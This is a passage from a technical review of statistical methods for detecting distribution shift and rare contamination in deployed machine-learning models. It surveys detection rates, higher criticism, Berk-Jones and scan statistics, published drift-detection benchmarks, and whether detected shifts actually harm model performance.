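With a hundred times as much data, the first five tests can detect a fraction about ten times smaller, but they need more new inputs to do so. The last test needs about six new inputs at either sample size.

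In *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024) explain the two rates with a pair of lemmas about an analyst who knows both p and g. In the first, both densities are positive everywhere. The analyst averages g(x)/p(x) − 1 over the production inputs, and the test detects fractions of order 1/√(nσ²), where σ² is the chi-square divergence defined above. A larger σ² lowers the detectable fraction, but the fraction still shrinks with n only as 1/√n.

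The second lemma applies when the new source puts a fixed share of its inputs in a region whose reference probability is at most of order 1/n. A test that raises an alarm at the first input in that region then detects fractions of order 1/n. For shift D, the region could be everything above 5. In 10,000 reference inputs, the expected number above 5 is 0.003, so false alarms are very rare. If the new source supplies an average of three inputs per sample, at least one lies above 5 in 95% of samples. No test can improve on the 1/n rate, because when ε is 1/n, 37% of production samples contain no input from the new source.

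The second lemma also covers intermediate cases. If the new source puts only a share of order n^(−γ) in the region, the detectable fraction is of order n^(γ − 1), which is smaller than 1/√n when γ is below one half.

The first lemma can greatly overstate power for moderate samples. With the cluster centered at 3 and a sample of 10,000 inputs, it predicts 80% power when only about three inputs come from the new source. But nearly all of σ² comes from values around 6, where g/p is huge, and only 2% of the new source's inputs exceed even 5. The formula applies to samples large enough to regularly contain values around 6.

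Gaucher and colleagues also measured the rates in simulations with two variables, comparing MMD with a test that uses labelled examples of the new source to estimate the density ratio g/p in bins. As the samples grew, the fraction that MMD could detect fell roughly as n^(−0.5), whether the new source was about 1.4, 2.8 or 5.7 standard deviations from the reference. For the density-ratio test, the exponents at those distances were −0.70, −0.76 and −0.95. A hundredfold increase in data therefore reduces the detectable fraction by a factor of 10 with MMD and, for the most distant source, by a factor of about 80 with the density-ratio test. MMD did better when samples were small and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

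### Tail runs and higher criticism

The tail-run test, in the last row of the table, counts production inputs from the top of the pooled data down to the first reference input. If nothing has shifted and the samples are the same size, a run of five or more has a probability of about 1/32, or 3.1%. A run of four or more has a probability of 6.2%, which is too high for a test at the 5% level. The test detects shift D about 98% of the time, but only about 24% of the time with the cluster at 3, because an ordinary reference input usually interrupts the run.

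Higher criticism is less dependent on the very top of the data. For every possible cut-off, it compares the number of production inputs above the cut-off, a, with the number of reference inputs above it, b. For equal samples and high cut-offs, the standardised difference is approximately

(a − b) / √(a + b),

and the test uses the largest value over all cut-offs. In effect, this is the KS test with each gap divided by its standard error.

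*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) retells the story John Tukey used to propose the idea. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's statistic standardises the number of significant results, which here gives −0.43. Donoho and Jin try every significance level instead of only 5%. In shift detection, each production input counts as one test, and its p-value is the share of the reference distribution that lies beyond it.

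One of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million scores, of which 0.1% come from a normal cluster centred at 2. The values of higher criticism with and without the cluster were well separated. The KS gap is 0.0007, half the threshold of 0.0014 for a known reference. But the expected excess of scores above a cut-off of about 3.3 is more than four standard errors.

In *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) call contamination dense if √n × ε grows without limit as the sample grows, and sparse if √n × ε tends to zero. They study one sample from a distribution that is symmetric about zero unless contaminated. The t-test, the sign test, the signed-rank test and a relative of the KS test all reach the best possible rate for dense contamination of normal data, but are far from it for sparse contamination.

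*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) extends the theory to the situation a detector faces, where the reference distribution is unknown. The KS test and the rank-based Wilcoxon test have no power in the sparse limit. Two-sample higher criticism detects every case in that limit that the likelihood-ratio test can, without needing to know both distributions as the likelihood-ratio test does.

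For normal data, Ingster derived the boundary of what is detectable in 1997. If ε = n^(−β) and the cluster lies at μ = √(2r log n), then detection is possible in large samples if r exceeds

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

With 100,000 inputs, this puts the boundary at about 1.5 standard deviations for 100 new inputs and 2.7 for ten.

Huang ran simulations at this sample size. When about 100 inputs were new, higher criticism did slightly worse than the likelihood-ratio test and better than the tail-run test, while KS and Wilcoxon had no power. When about ten were new, the tail-run test beat higher criticism, but both did much worse than the likelihood-ratio test. When 10% of the inputs were new and their shift was very small, KS, Wilcoxon and higher criticism all did nearly as well as the likelihood-ratio test, and the tail-run test did clearly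 worse.

Shift D follows the same pattern. At a cut-off between the reference inputs and the cluster, higher criticism gives (10 − 0)/√10 = 3.2. This is about equal to the 5% critical value, so the test would detect the shift only about half the time. Its critical value is higher because it tries thousands of cut-offs, whereas the tail-run test uses only one place.

Ingster's boundary is also a poor guide for samples of 10,000. It puts the detection limit for ε = 0.001 at about 2.1 standard deviations, so the cluster at 3 should be detectable. But the excess of points above the best cut-off averages only 1.1 standard errors.

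### The Berk-Jones correction

Higher criticism has a weakness at the most extreme inputs. It divides each deviation by its standard error, but *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) explains that this makes deviations comparable only if they are roughly normal. The smallest p-value in a sample has a very skewed distribution, and by chance it is sometimes close enough to zero to produce an enormous standardised value.

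With 100 inputs and a 1% false alarm rate, the critical value must exceed 10, so the test would miss a deviation of 5.8 standard deviations in the middle of the data. In Donoho and Jin's simulations with 1,000 inputs, the 1% critical value is similarly high at 10.08, but it falls to 3.95 if the test excludes p-values below 1/1,000.

In a two-sample test, this problem depends on the relative sample sizes. If the samples are equal in size, the highest input can contribute a value of only about 1. If the reference sample is 100 times as large as the production sample, a single production input ranked highest gives a value of 10, which happens by chance about 1% of the time.

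The exact Berk-Jones statistic avoids the problem by using probabilities instead of standard errors. It sorts the n p-values and calculates the probability that the smallest would be as low as it was, then does the same for the second smallest, and so on. Each calculation uses the exact distribution of that ordered value, a beta distribution. The statistic is the smallest of these probabilities, so it picks out the most surprising deviation wherever it occurs. Moscovich and colleagues prove that it also reaches Ingster's boundary.

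They then compared four tests over many combinations of ε and μ, with 1,000 or 10,000 inputs and a known reference distribution. The sum of the inputs was best when the new inputs were relatively common but close to the reference. Higher criticism was best when the new inputs were very few but far from the reference, and the largest single input was a close second. Berk-Jones was best between these two cases.

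### Heavy tails and the scan statistic

All these tests count inputs beyond a cut-off, which works well if the reference distribution has few inputs there. But many quantities, such as payments and file sizes, have heavy tails, so ordinary inputs can lie very far from the average.

Suppose the reference is a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and ten of 10,000 production inputs come from a new source whose values all lie between 99.5 and 100.5. About 32 inputs would exceed 99.5 even without the new source, so ten more are an excess of only 1.8 standard errors. But only 0.3 inputs would be expected between 99.5 and 100.5, and the probability of ten or more falling there by chance is about two in a trillion.

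A scan statistic searches over intervals instead of cut-offs. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, prove that if the reference distribution's tail follows a power law, no test based on cut-offs, including higher criticism and Berk-Jones, reaches the detection boundary. The scan statistic does, apart from constants. For a Cauchy reference, 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.001, the formulas give a detection limit at a distance of about 10 for the scan statistic and about 100 for the best cut-off.

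In experiments with 30,000 inputs, the scan statistic did better when the tails were heaviest, and the cut-off tests did better as the tails got lighter. The number of intervals explains part of this. A sample of 10,000 has about 50 million intervals that start and end at an input, so the search is slow and chance produces more extreme results. A p-value of two in a trillion remains significant after correction for 50 million intervals, but a p-value of one in a million does not.

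Arias-Castro and Ying assume that the analyst knows the reference distribution. A detector with only a reference sample the same size as the production sample loses most of the advantage. If an interval contains ten production inputs and no reference inputs, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 1,024, however narrow the interval is. That is not significant in a search over millions of intervals. With a million reference inputs, about 32 would fall between 99.5 and 100.5, and ten production inputs there would again be overwhelming evidence of a shift.

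### Choosing where to look

The tail-run test and higher criticism need a score that ranks inputs. For photographs, the score could be a model's uncertainty or the distance to the nearest reference photograph. Neither test can detect new inputs that receive ordinary scores, so the user has to guess in advance what makes an input unusual.

A detector can try several scores, but then it has to correct for the number of tests. Suppose the ten new inputs of shift D lie at one end of one of 32 principal components, and the detector runs a tail-run test at both ends of each component. With 64 tests, the simplest correction sets each test's significance level at 0.08%, which requires a run of 11 instead of five and lowers the power from 98% to about 53%.

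A larger reference sample makes up for much of this loss. If the reference sample has 100,000 inputs and the production sample has 10,000, then without a shift, each of the highest inputs has only a 1 in 11 chance of coming from production. Three production inputs in a row at the top are therefore significant even after the correction for 64 tests, and the detector would almost always catch the shift.

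A detector that has examples of the new source does not need to search. Gaucher and colleagues applied their density-ratio test to blood samples, in which doctors look for rare types of cell. They had 62 samples from three patients and seven laboratories, with seven measurements per cell and labels for ten cell types. They removed one cell type, added it back in different proportions, and tested samples of 10,000 cells. One type made up about 1% of cells on average, and at that proportion the density-ratio test raised an alarm more than 75% of the time. MMD had low power for all four cell types they tried, including one that made up 24% of cells.

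This comparison favours the test with labelled examples in two ways. The test uses information that MMD does not use, and it can ignore changes that affect MMD. The shares of the other cell types varied between samples, with standard deviations of up to 94% of the average share, and a general two-sample test also counts this variation as a shift.

The density-ratio test allows for some change in the mix of reference clusters, but it can raise a false alarm when a cluster that is rare in the training data becomes common in production, because that cluster can look like the new source. In one simulation with two clusters, the test raised no false alarms when the reference data was split equally and production inputs were split 90% to 10%. When the training data was split 90% to 10% and production inputs were split equally, it raised a false alarm every time. It raised none when the training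 split was 80% to 20%.

### SPARKER

A detector without a score or labelled examples has to search the whole representation. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called SPARKER that limits this search to a few small regions. It models the logarithm of the density ratio as a sum of a few Gaussian kernels, usually five, and fits each kernel's position and height to the data.

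The bumps start wide, so each responds to distant inputs, and become narrower during training. Their formula also makes them compete, which discourages several bumps from settling on the same cluster. The test computes a likelihood ratio at several widths and combines the results. To set the threshold, Grosso and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 300 resampled datasets without anomalies.

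They limit the number of bumps because each additional bump can fit another chance concentration of inputs, which increases the statistic when nothing has shifted and so raises the threshold. Searching many intervals raises a scan statistic's threshold in the same way.

One experiment added pictures of striped textures to photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and compared them on 1,000 outputs of an image classifier. When 1% of the pictures were striped textures, SPARKER had a power of 46% at a 5% false alarm rate, while methods designed to find inputs outside the normal range had a power below 20%. The classifier assigned the striped pictures to known classes with high confidence, so they did not stand out as uncertain.

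In another experiment, a language model wrote imitation lines of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and the researchers mixed them into samples of 1,000 lines. When 5% of the lines were imitations, SPARKER detected them almost every time, with at least five times the power of the other methods they tried.

The imitations were probably easier to detect because they were repetitive. Many began with the same few words, including a phrase that never occurs in the poem, so they formed tight groups in the representation. The same number of more varied lines from a new source would be harder to detect with a few narrow bumps. Grosso and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not suit changes spread across the whole distribution.

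In the simpler test cases, new clusters farther into the tail of the reference distribution needed fewer inputs to be detected. These cases used an exponential reference distribution with about 2,000 inputs, and cluster sizes chosen to make all the clusters about equally hard to detect. A cluster in the dense part of the distribution needed about 90 inputs, one in the tail needed ten, and one in the extreme tail needed five.

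### Robustness and sensitivity

If ten inputs can trigger a test, ten recording errors can too. A detector that must not raise an alarm when up to k inputs take arbitrary wrong values cannot detect a new source that supplies k inputs or fewer, because the errors could produce the same values as the new source.

The KS test is very robust in this sense. With 10,000 production inputs, changing one of them moves the statistic by at most 0.0001, so errors in a handful of inputs barely affect it. For the same reason, the test misses shift D. The Wasserstein distance is much less robust. A single production value of 1,000 in otherwise standard normal data adds about 0.1 to the distance, twice the effect of shift A.

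Errors in the reference sample can hide a shift. One faulty reference value of 1,000 reduces the tail run in shift D from about 11 to zero. Higher criticism falls only from 3.2 to 2.7, because it can still compare ten production inputs with one reference input.

A common compromise is to limit how much any one input can contribute. Grosso and colleagues restrict the heights of SPARKER's bumps, following Peter Huber's theory of robust tests, which caps each input's likelihood ratio. In shift D, a typical new input adds about 25 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If each input's ratio is capped at 10, it adds at most 2.3, so the ten new inputs together add at most 23 instead of about 250. That would still be strong evidence for an analyst who knew where to look, but a detector that searches many regions needs more evidence.

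If errors occur regularly, the detector can estimate their usual rate from the reference sample. Suppose faulty sensors put three extreme values into each sample, in the same range as the ten new inputs of shift D. The new sample then has 13 values in that range and the reference sample has three, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. The faulty values raise the probability of such an uneven split by chance from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

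## What drift-detection benchmarks found

Unlike the simulated power studies, which used artificial distributions, most benchmarks of shift detectors start from real images or records and change them deliberately, so the experimenters know when a detector should raise an alarm. The results depend on the divergence, representation, sample size, threshold and time window, and many comparisons vary several of these at once.

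### Ten kinds of shift in small images

In 2019, Rabanser and colleagues compared detectors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each dataset supplied 10,000 reference images and up to 10,000 production images, which they altered in ten ways:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- random rotations, translations and zooms at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to make a classifier fail
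- removal of images from one class
- removal of images from one class, combined with rotations and similar changes to half the images
- removal of every class but one, combined with changes to some of the remaining images.

Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The table shows the share of all shifts that each method detected with 1,000 production images. The KS column applies a Bonferroni correction to separate tests on each variable, and MMD uses the median bandwidth. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each image, here to 32 numbers. The untrained version has random weights.

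| Representation | KS tests | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 54% | 55% |
| Principal components | 54% | 55% |
| Random projections | 55% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 56% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 55% | 59% |
| Classifier outputs | 70% | 50% |

Choosing between KS and MMD made a difference of one percentage point on the first three representations and 20 points on the classifier's outputs. Switching from pixels to outputs helped the KS tests and slightly hurt MMD, so the effect of a divergence depends partly on the representation.

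A likely reason is that a confident classifier gives most classes a probability close to zero. If the probability of "ship" typically rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the order of the values changes, which changes the KS statistic. MMD depends on the distances between values, which hardly change.

In Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark, KS tests on the classifier's outputs were the best method overall, but their performance varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the tests detected all the medium and large image changes, 70% of the class removals and only 10% of the weakest noise. The researchers had expected separate KS tests to compare less well with MMD because they require a correction for multiple tests.

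### The same statistic on pixels and on outputs

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, by Pullu and colleagues at the Turkish e-commerce company Trendyol, repeats these experiments with KS tests on pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Each method's detection rates differed from the original rates by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MMD detected 7% of the adversarial shifts and 27% of the class removals. Neither version of the KS tests detected any adversarial shifts or more than 13% of the class removals. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, so the 7% is a single detection, about what false alarms alone would produce. The 27% is four detections, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 52%.

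In the original study, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% of adversarial shifts with the same number of images, averaged over both datasets. Adversarial changes are meant to alter a classifier's outputs, and they barely affect the distribution of any single pixel. Weak noise changes the pixel distributions but has little effect on the outputs. A detector that monitors only pixels or only outputs will therefore miss some shifts that monitoring the other would reveal.

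Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, conclude that how a detector describes the data matters more than which distance it computes from that description. This conclusion depends partly on their definitions. They count bins, nearest neighbours and kernels as descriptions, so switching from a binned Jensen-Shannon divergence to MMD would count as a change of description, although it also changes the divergence. They compare distances such as Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon on the same bins, but smooth f-divergences like these nearly agree on mild shifts, so a small difference between them is unsurprising.

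### Changes in mean, variance and correlation

The choice of divergence measure matters much more when each experiment contains only one kind of change. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 normally distributed variables and changed all of them slightly.

Their main method splits the training, reference and production data into batches of 100 inputs. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a production batch, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average distances differ. They applied it to MMD, the Wasserstein distance and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and compared the results with separate KS tests. The table shows detection rates with 5,000 inputs in each of the three datasets.

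| Change | KS tests | MMD | Wasserstein | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean moves by 0.03 | 87% | 48% | 7% | 3% |
| Every variance rises by 1% | 2% | 7% | 84% | 54% |
| Every pair of variables gets a correlation of 0.06 | 5% | 45% | 6% | 94% |

With batches of 100 inputs in 100 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance mostly reflects how far apart typical inputs lie, so it responds well to the change in variance and poorly to the changes in mean and correlation. In the reference distribution, the squared distance between two inputs averages 200. Raising every variance by 1% adds 1 to the average squared distance between a training and a production input, while moving every mean by 0.03 adds only 0.09. Changing the correlations doesn't affect the average.

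Sample size can distort such comparisons. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues gave every method about the same amount of computation, which allowed 87,900 inputs for the faster KS tests, 10,000 for the batched MMD test and 5,000 for the batched Wasserstein test. With 87,900 inputs instead of 5,000, the KS tests' detection rate rose from 9% to 100% for a change of 0.01 in every mean, and from 12% to 100% for a 5% rise in variance.

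The same problem affects the paper's comparison between batching and permutation tests. With a mean shift of 0.04, batched MMD detected 99% of shifts and the permutation version 16%, but the permutation version had only 100 inputs. The result shows that batching uses limited computing time efficiently, but not that it extracts more information from the same inputs.

Since no distance worked for all three changes, Tan and colleagues also trained models to combine the results of all four tests. The best, a small neural network, was correct in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for the best single test. However, it was trained on the same kinds of shift it was tested on, and it raised false alarms in 9% of unshifted cases.

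### Retinal images

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared a classifier two-sample test, MMD with a learned deep kernel, and KS tests on the outputs of a model that grades diabetic eye disease. It used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients.

The simulated shifts restricted the production sample to one group of patients or images, such as women or patients with other eye diseases. Each photograph in such a sample could also have come from the reference distribution, so a search for individual outliers would not reveal the change. The next table shows the first two methods' detection rates after training on 1,000 images from each distribution. Its second column gives the share of the reference distribution that the restriction removed.

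| Production images | Share removed | Classifier, 100 test images | Classifier, 500 test images | MMD, 100 test images | MMD, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases present | 90% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Lower image quality | 60% | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Women only | 40% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The classifier could learn the difference, but it needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift in patient sex 79% of the time with 500 test images. Neither of the other two methods detected this shift reliably. It was also hard to detect when production data included only Latin American patients, who made up about 70% of the reference data. The classifier detected this second shift almost perfectly with 2,000 training images, while the other two methods failed.

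The KS tests use the outputs of the model already in operation, so they need no training images from production. They detected the change in eye diseases every time with 100 images. When production contained only photographs too poor to interpret, a kind absent from the reference data, the KS tests and the classifier needed about 50 test images to detect the shift, and MMD needed about 200.

The network's design mattered at least as much as the statistic, so these results don't show that a classifier's score is a better divergence than MMD in general. When Koch and colleagues replaced the large network in the classifier test with a shallow one, its detection rate for lower image quality fell from 100% to 18%. On the ethnicity shifts, MMD did slightly better than the classifier with 500 test images. The MMD test used smaller images to save memory, but this explains little of the gap on image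 quality, because a classifier given the small images still detected 98% of shifts with 500 test images. Koch and colleagues suspect that the gap exists mainly because researchers know much more about training classifiers than about training kernels.

### False alarms by batch size

A fair comparison also requires equal false alarm rates. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring, with one batch a day of census records containing 14 variables. The PSI detector used ten bins and a fixed limit of 0.2. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm when nothing had shifted.

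| Inputs per day | PSI | KS | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With ten equally filled bins and 50 inputs, the PSI of an unshifted variable averages about 0.18, so at least one of 14 variables will almost always exceed 0.2. With 100 inputs, the same approximation predicts about seven days of alarms, far fewer than the 29 observed. Some variables probably have rare values that leave bins nearly empty, which makes the PSI less stable.

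The KS and MMD detectors use thresholds set at a 5% significance level, so their false alarm rates hardly depend on batch size. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it. Fourteen independent KS tests without correction would raise an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, so the supposedly uncorrected version probably applied a correction too.

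In a second experiment, the ages in the data rose gradually by up to 20 years over ten days. With 200 inputs a day, KS raised an alarm on 90% of those days, PSI on 84% and MMD on none. The dimension of the data can't explain MMD's failure, because a kernel test on 14 standardised variables would easily detect a 20-year shift, which is about one and a half standard deviations of age in this dataset.

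The scale of the variables is a more likely cause. The paper's preprocessing steps do not include rescaling, and one variable in this dataset is a census weight that typically exceeds 100,000. If that variable determined the distances and hence the bandwidth, a 20-year change in age would barely affect the similarity of two records.

### A production table with synthetic drift

Pullu and colleagues also tested detectors on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol's recommendation system. The features were real, but the data had no usable outcomes, so they created a synthetic label. At first, a row's label was positive if a recommended collection of products had any visual similarity to the product that prompted it. They then simulated drift by switching some rows to a rule based on textual similarity, which gave a different label for 57% of rows. The features stayed the same, and the detectors compared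 ten features and the label together.

The benchmark divided its table into 50 consecutive batches of about 2.75 million rows and introduced sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring drift after 60% of them. Across all 50 batches, including those before the drift, 5% to 10% of labels changed in the strong version and 0.3% to 0.6% in the weak version. Once the drift was complete, about 26% of a batch's labels had changed in the strong version and 1.4% in the weak one.

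The table shows average results under strong drift for the two methods that could distinguish it from no drift. The MMD test estimates the kernel from 200 random cosine waves instead of comparing every pair of inputs, so its running time grows linearly with the number of rows.

| Method | Drifted batches detected | False alarms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random cosines | 80.4% | 3.2% | set from batches before the drift |
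| Sliced Wasserstein | 82.7% | about 10% | fixed at 0.05 |

KS tests on each variable separately raised an alarm on every batch, with or without drift. Two columns held identification numbers, which differed between the reference and production rows because those rows came from different parts of the data. The KS gap in those columns was about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 in the label under strong drift. The threshold for these samples was about 0.02, so KS tests could probably have detected the strong drift if the detector had left out the identification numbers.

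An ordinary MMD test on 3,000 rows also raised false alarms on 98% of unshifted batches. The way Pullu and colleagues selected the rows is a more likely cause than the small differences in bandwidth they suspect, because a properly run permutation test keeps its false alarm rate at any bandwidth. Their selection may have given the reference and production rows different distributions, which the test correctly detected. The version with random cosines avoided these alarms because its threshold allowed for normal differences between batches.

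That threshold depended heavily on batch 25, which came before the drift. Its recommended collections were 19% larger than usual and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. Its MMD was about 20 times the pre-drift average, which raised the threshold, the 99th percentile of 29 batches, almost as high. Batch 25 was the only false alarm, and counting it once in each scenario gives the 3.2% false alarm rate. The difference in the data was real, but the researchers had not introduced it.

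No method reliably detected the weak drift. MMD detected none of it, and sliced Wasserstein raised alarms about as often with the drift as without it. But the data probably contained enough evidence for better detection. In a fully drifted batch, the share of positive labels rose by about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than four standard errors with 100,000 reference rows. Ordinary variation between batches could hide part of this rise, and a threshold set mainly by batch 25 made detection much harder. Pullu and colleagues also describe the result as a failure in this configuration, not as a fundamental limit.

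Standard benchmarks can contain unplanned differences too. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. Sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

### Time windows

Most of these experiments compare two complete samples, but a deployed detector also has to select the inputs for each sample. If a fault begins at noon, only half of that day's inputs come from the new distribution, which halves the KS gap and the MMD.

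A shorter window can exclude the older inputs, but it contains less data. If only the last 1,000 inputs have changed and the reference sample is very large, the difference in means is about three times as many standard errors from zero in a 1,000-input window as in a 10,000-input window. A longer window is better for a rare source that appears steadily. At a contamination fraction of 0.1%, the 10,000-input window contains an average of ten inputs from that source, compared with one in the 1,000-input window.

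The reference window also affects which failures a detector can catch. Pullu and colleagues compared each window of 5,000 inputs with the previous 5,000 on artificial data streams, but used a fixed reference sample on the production table. A moving reference adapts to normal change, but it can also adapt to a slow failure. Suppose a mean drifts by 0.005 standard deviations a day and each day has 10,000 inputs. A comparison with the previous day detects the change only about 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. After 50 days, a comparison with the original reference sample shows a difference of about 18 standard errors.

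The rules for counting alarms can also change which detector appears best. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) studies detectors that monitor a model's errors and therefore need labels. On one stream with gradual drift, it scored three detectors by their delays, missed changes and time between false alarms. One of them, DDM, scored best when the errors came from a naive Bayes classifier and worst when they came from a decision tree.

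Iovine and colleagues recommend counting an alarm as a detection only if it falls within a set window after a change. They also separate repeated alarms for the same change from false alarms. Without such rules, a detector that correctly raises five alarms during one long failure could appear to have one success and four false alarms.

### How rarely benchmarks include rare changes

Most benchmark shifts affect a large share of the inputs. For example, *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares two-sample tests on a "localized" change that contaminates 10% of the data, with samples of 20,000. The KS threshold at that sample size is about 1.4%. The table gives the smallest change in each experiment in this section.

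| Data | Smallest change | Share of inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and CIFAR-10 | a tenth of one class removed | about 1% |
| Production table | weak drift, once complete | 1.4% |
| One-dimensional mixture | localized contamination | 10% |
| Retinal images | only Latin American patients remain | about 30% |
| 100 normal variables | small change to every input | 100% |
| Census records | higher ages | 100% |

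Koch and colleagues also tried milder changes in image quality by drawing lower-quality photographs more often. But even the mildest version made each of these photographs five times as likely to be drawn as a higher-quality one, which would raise their share from 40% to about 77%.

The averages in the 2019 study can also make its smaller shifts seem easier to detect than they were. With 1,000 images, KS tests on classifier outputs detected 54% of the shifts labelled 10%. That average includes the two combinations of class removal and image changes, which the tests detected every time. Regardless of the label, one always alters half the images and the other always removes nine of the ten classes. Excluding these combinations lowers the detection rate at 10% to about 43%.

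Removing a tenth of one class is the only change in that study that affects about 1% of the data. It lowers the class's share from 10% to 9.1%. Even a detector that counted the class perfectly would find this change only about 15% of the time with 1,000 production images and about 60% of the time with 10,000. In the reproduction, the typical p-values of the KS tests and MMD stayed above 0.05 at every sample size.

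Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better when only 10% of inputs are anomalous. None of these benchmarks tests a shift like D, in which a new source supplies 0.1% of inputs. In a sample of 1,000 images, such a source would contribute one image on average, and most methods would flag the shift no more often than they raise false alarms.

A method's average score on large shifts is a poor guide to how well it detects a new source that supplies only a small share of production images. The most successful method of 2019 runs a KS test on each of ten classifier outputs. With 10,000 reference images, each test raises an alarm only when the KS gap reaches about 5.7% for 1,000 production images, or 2.4% for 10,000. The KS gap cannot exceed the new source's share of the production images, so a source that supplies 1% of them would usually go undetected at either sample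 size, even if the classifier's outputs for those images were unlike any in the reference sample.

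## Whether the shifts that trigger alarms are the harmful ones

Most of the benchmarks above count every detected change as a success, whether or not it hurts the model's performance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call a shift benign if the model's performance does not fall substantially, and argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. A divergence cannot make this distinction because it weighs inputs by their probability or by the distances between them, and neither measures the consequences of the model's errors.

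### Three shifts with the same divergence

Suppose a third of a roadside camera's photographs show dry roads, a third wet roads and a third fog, and the model misclassifies 2% of the dry-road photographs, 2% of the wet-road ones and 30% of the fog ones. Its overall error rate is 11.3%. A shift of ten percentage points from dry roads to wet roads leaves the error rate unchanged. The same size of shift from dry roads to fog raises it to 14.1%, and from fog to dry roads lowers it to 8.5%. Any given f-divergence has the same value for all three shifts. Total variation, for example, is 0.10 each time. The Wasserstein distance and MMD can differ between the shifts, but only because some kinds of photograph look more alike than others.

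*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared input shift with a tumour classifier's loss of performance at two outside sites. It concluded that input shift shows that something has changed but does not reliably predict harm, and it therefore calls input shift an "unsigned" measure.

Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. If the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, then

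change in error rate = average of e under q − average of e under p.

An integral probability metric finds the largest difference between the means of any function in a class under two distributions, but harm depends on the difference for one function, e, the model's probability of error on each input. Because e lies between 0 and 1, the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation between the distributions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound. A small total variation therefore rules out a large change in the error rate, but the error rate can stay the same even when the total variation is large. An operator who knew e could average it over the production sample to estimate the new error rate. In practice e is unknown, so methods that target harm have to estimate it or collect some labels.

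Leest and colleagues report that operators rely on measures of feature drift even though these correlate only weakly with loss of performance. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that both raised false alarms and missed harmful shifts. The detector, which compared a model's internal activations, raised an alarm on 59% of the data windows from an unfamiliar type of radio channel, although the model's squared error there was only 0.99 to 1.09 times its usual value. It missed the effect of movement on the familiar channel type, where the error rose to as much as 2.7 times its usual value. A monitor that estimated the model's error raised an alarm in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of benign ones.

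### Chest X-rays with unchanged outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created shifts that could not affect a model's answers. They used two public classifiers of chest X-rays, trained on images from different hospitals. Each classifier computes a vector h of 1,024 internal features and turns it into 18 raw scores, called logits, through a final linear layer:

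z = Wh + b.

Adding a vector v to the features leaves every logit unchanged if Wv = 0. Seven of the 18 outputs have weights of practically zero, so the matrix W has rank 11 and there are 1,013 independent directions of this kind. Badea and colleagues moved the features of 2,000 images along one such direction, at three strengths in each model. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

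An MMD test on 64 principal components of the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while an MMD test on five of the logits raised none. The feature test was correct that the distribution of features had changed, but no prediction was any worse. The interventions' MMD values fell within the range that ordinary changes to the images produced, so the interventions were not unusually large.

A second set of interventions added a fixed amount to the five logits by making the smallest possible change to the features. In two further models, the logit test detected all four of the larger changes, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate, while the feature test detected none. But in the original models, the feature test detected five of the six changes and the logit test only three, so neither test is always more sensitive.

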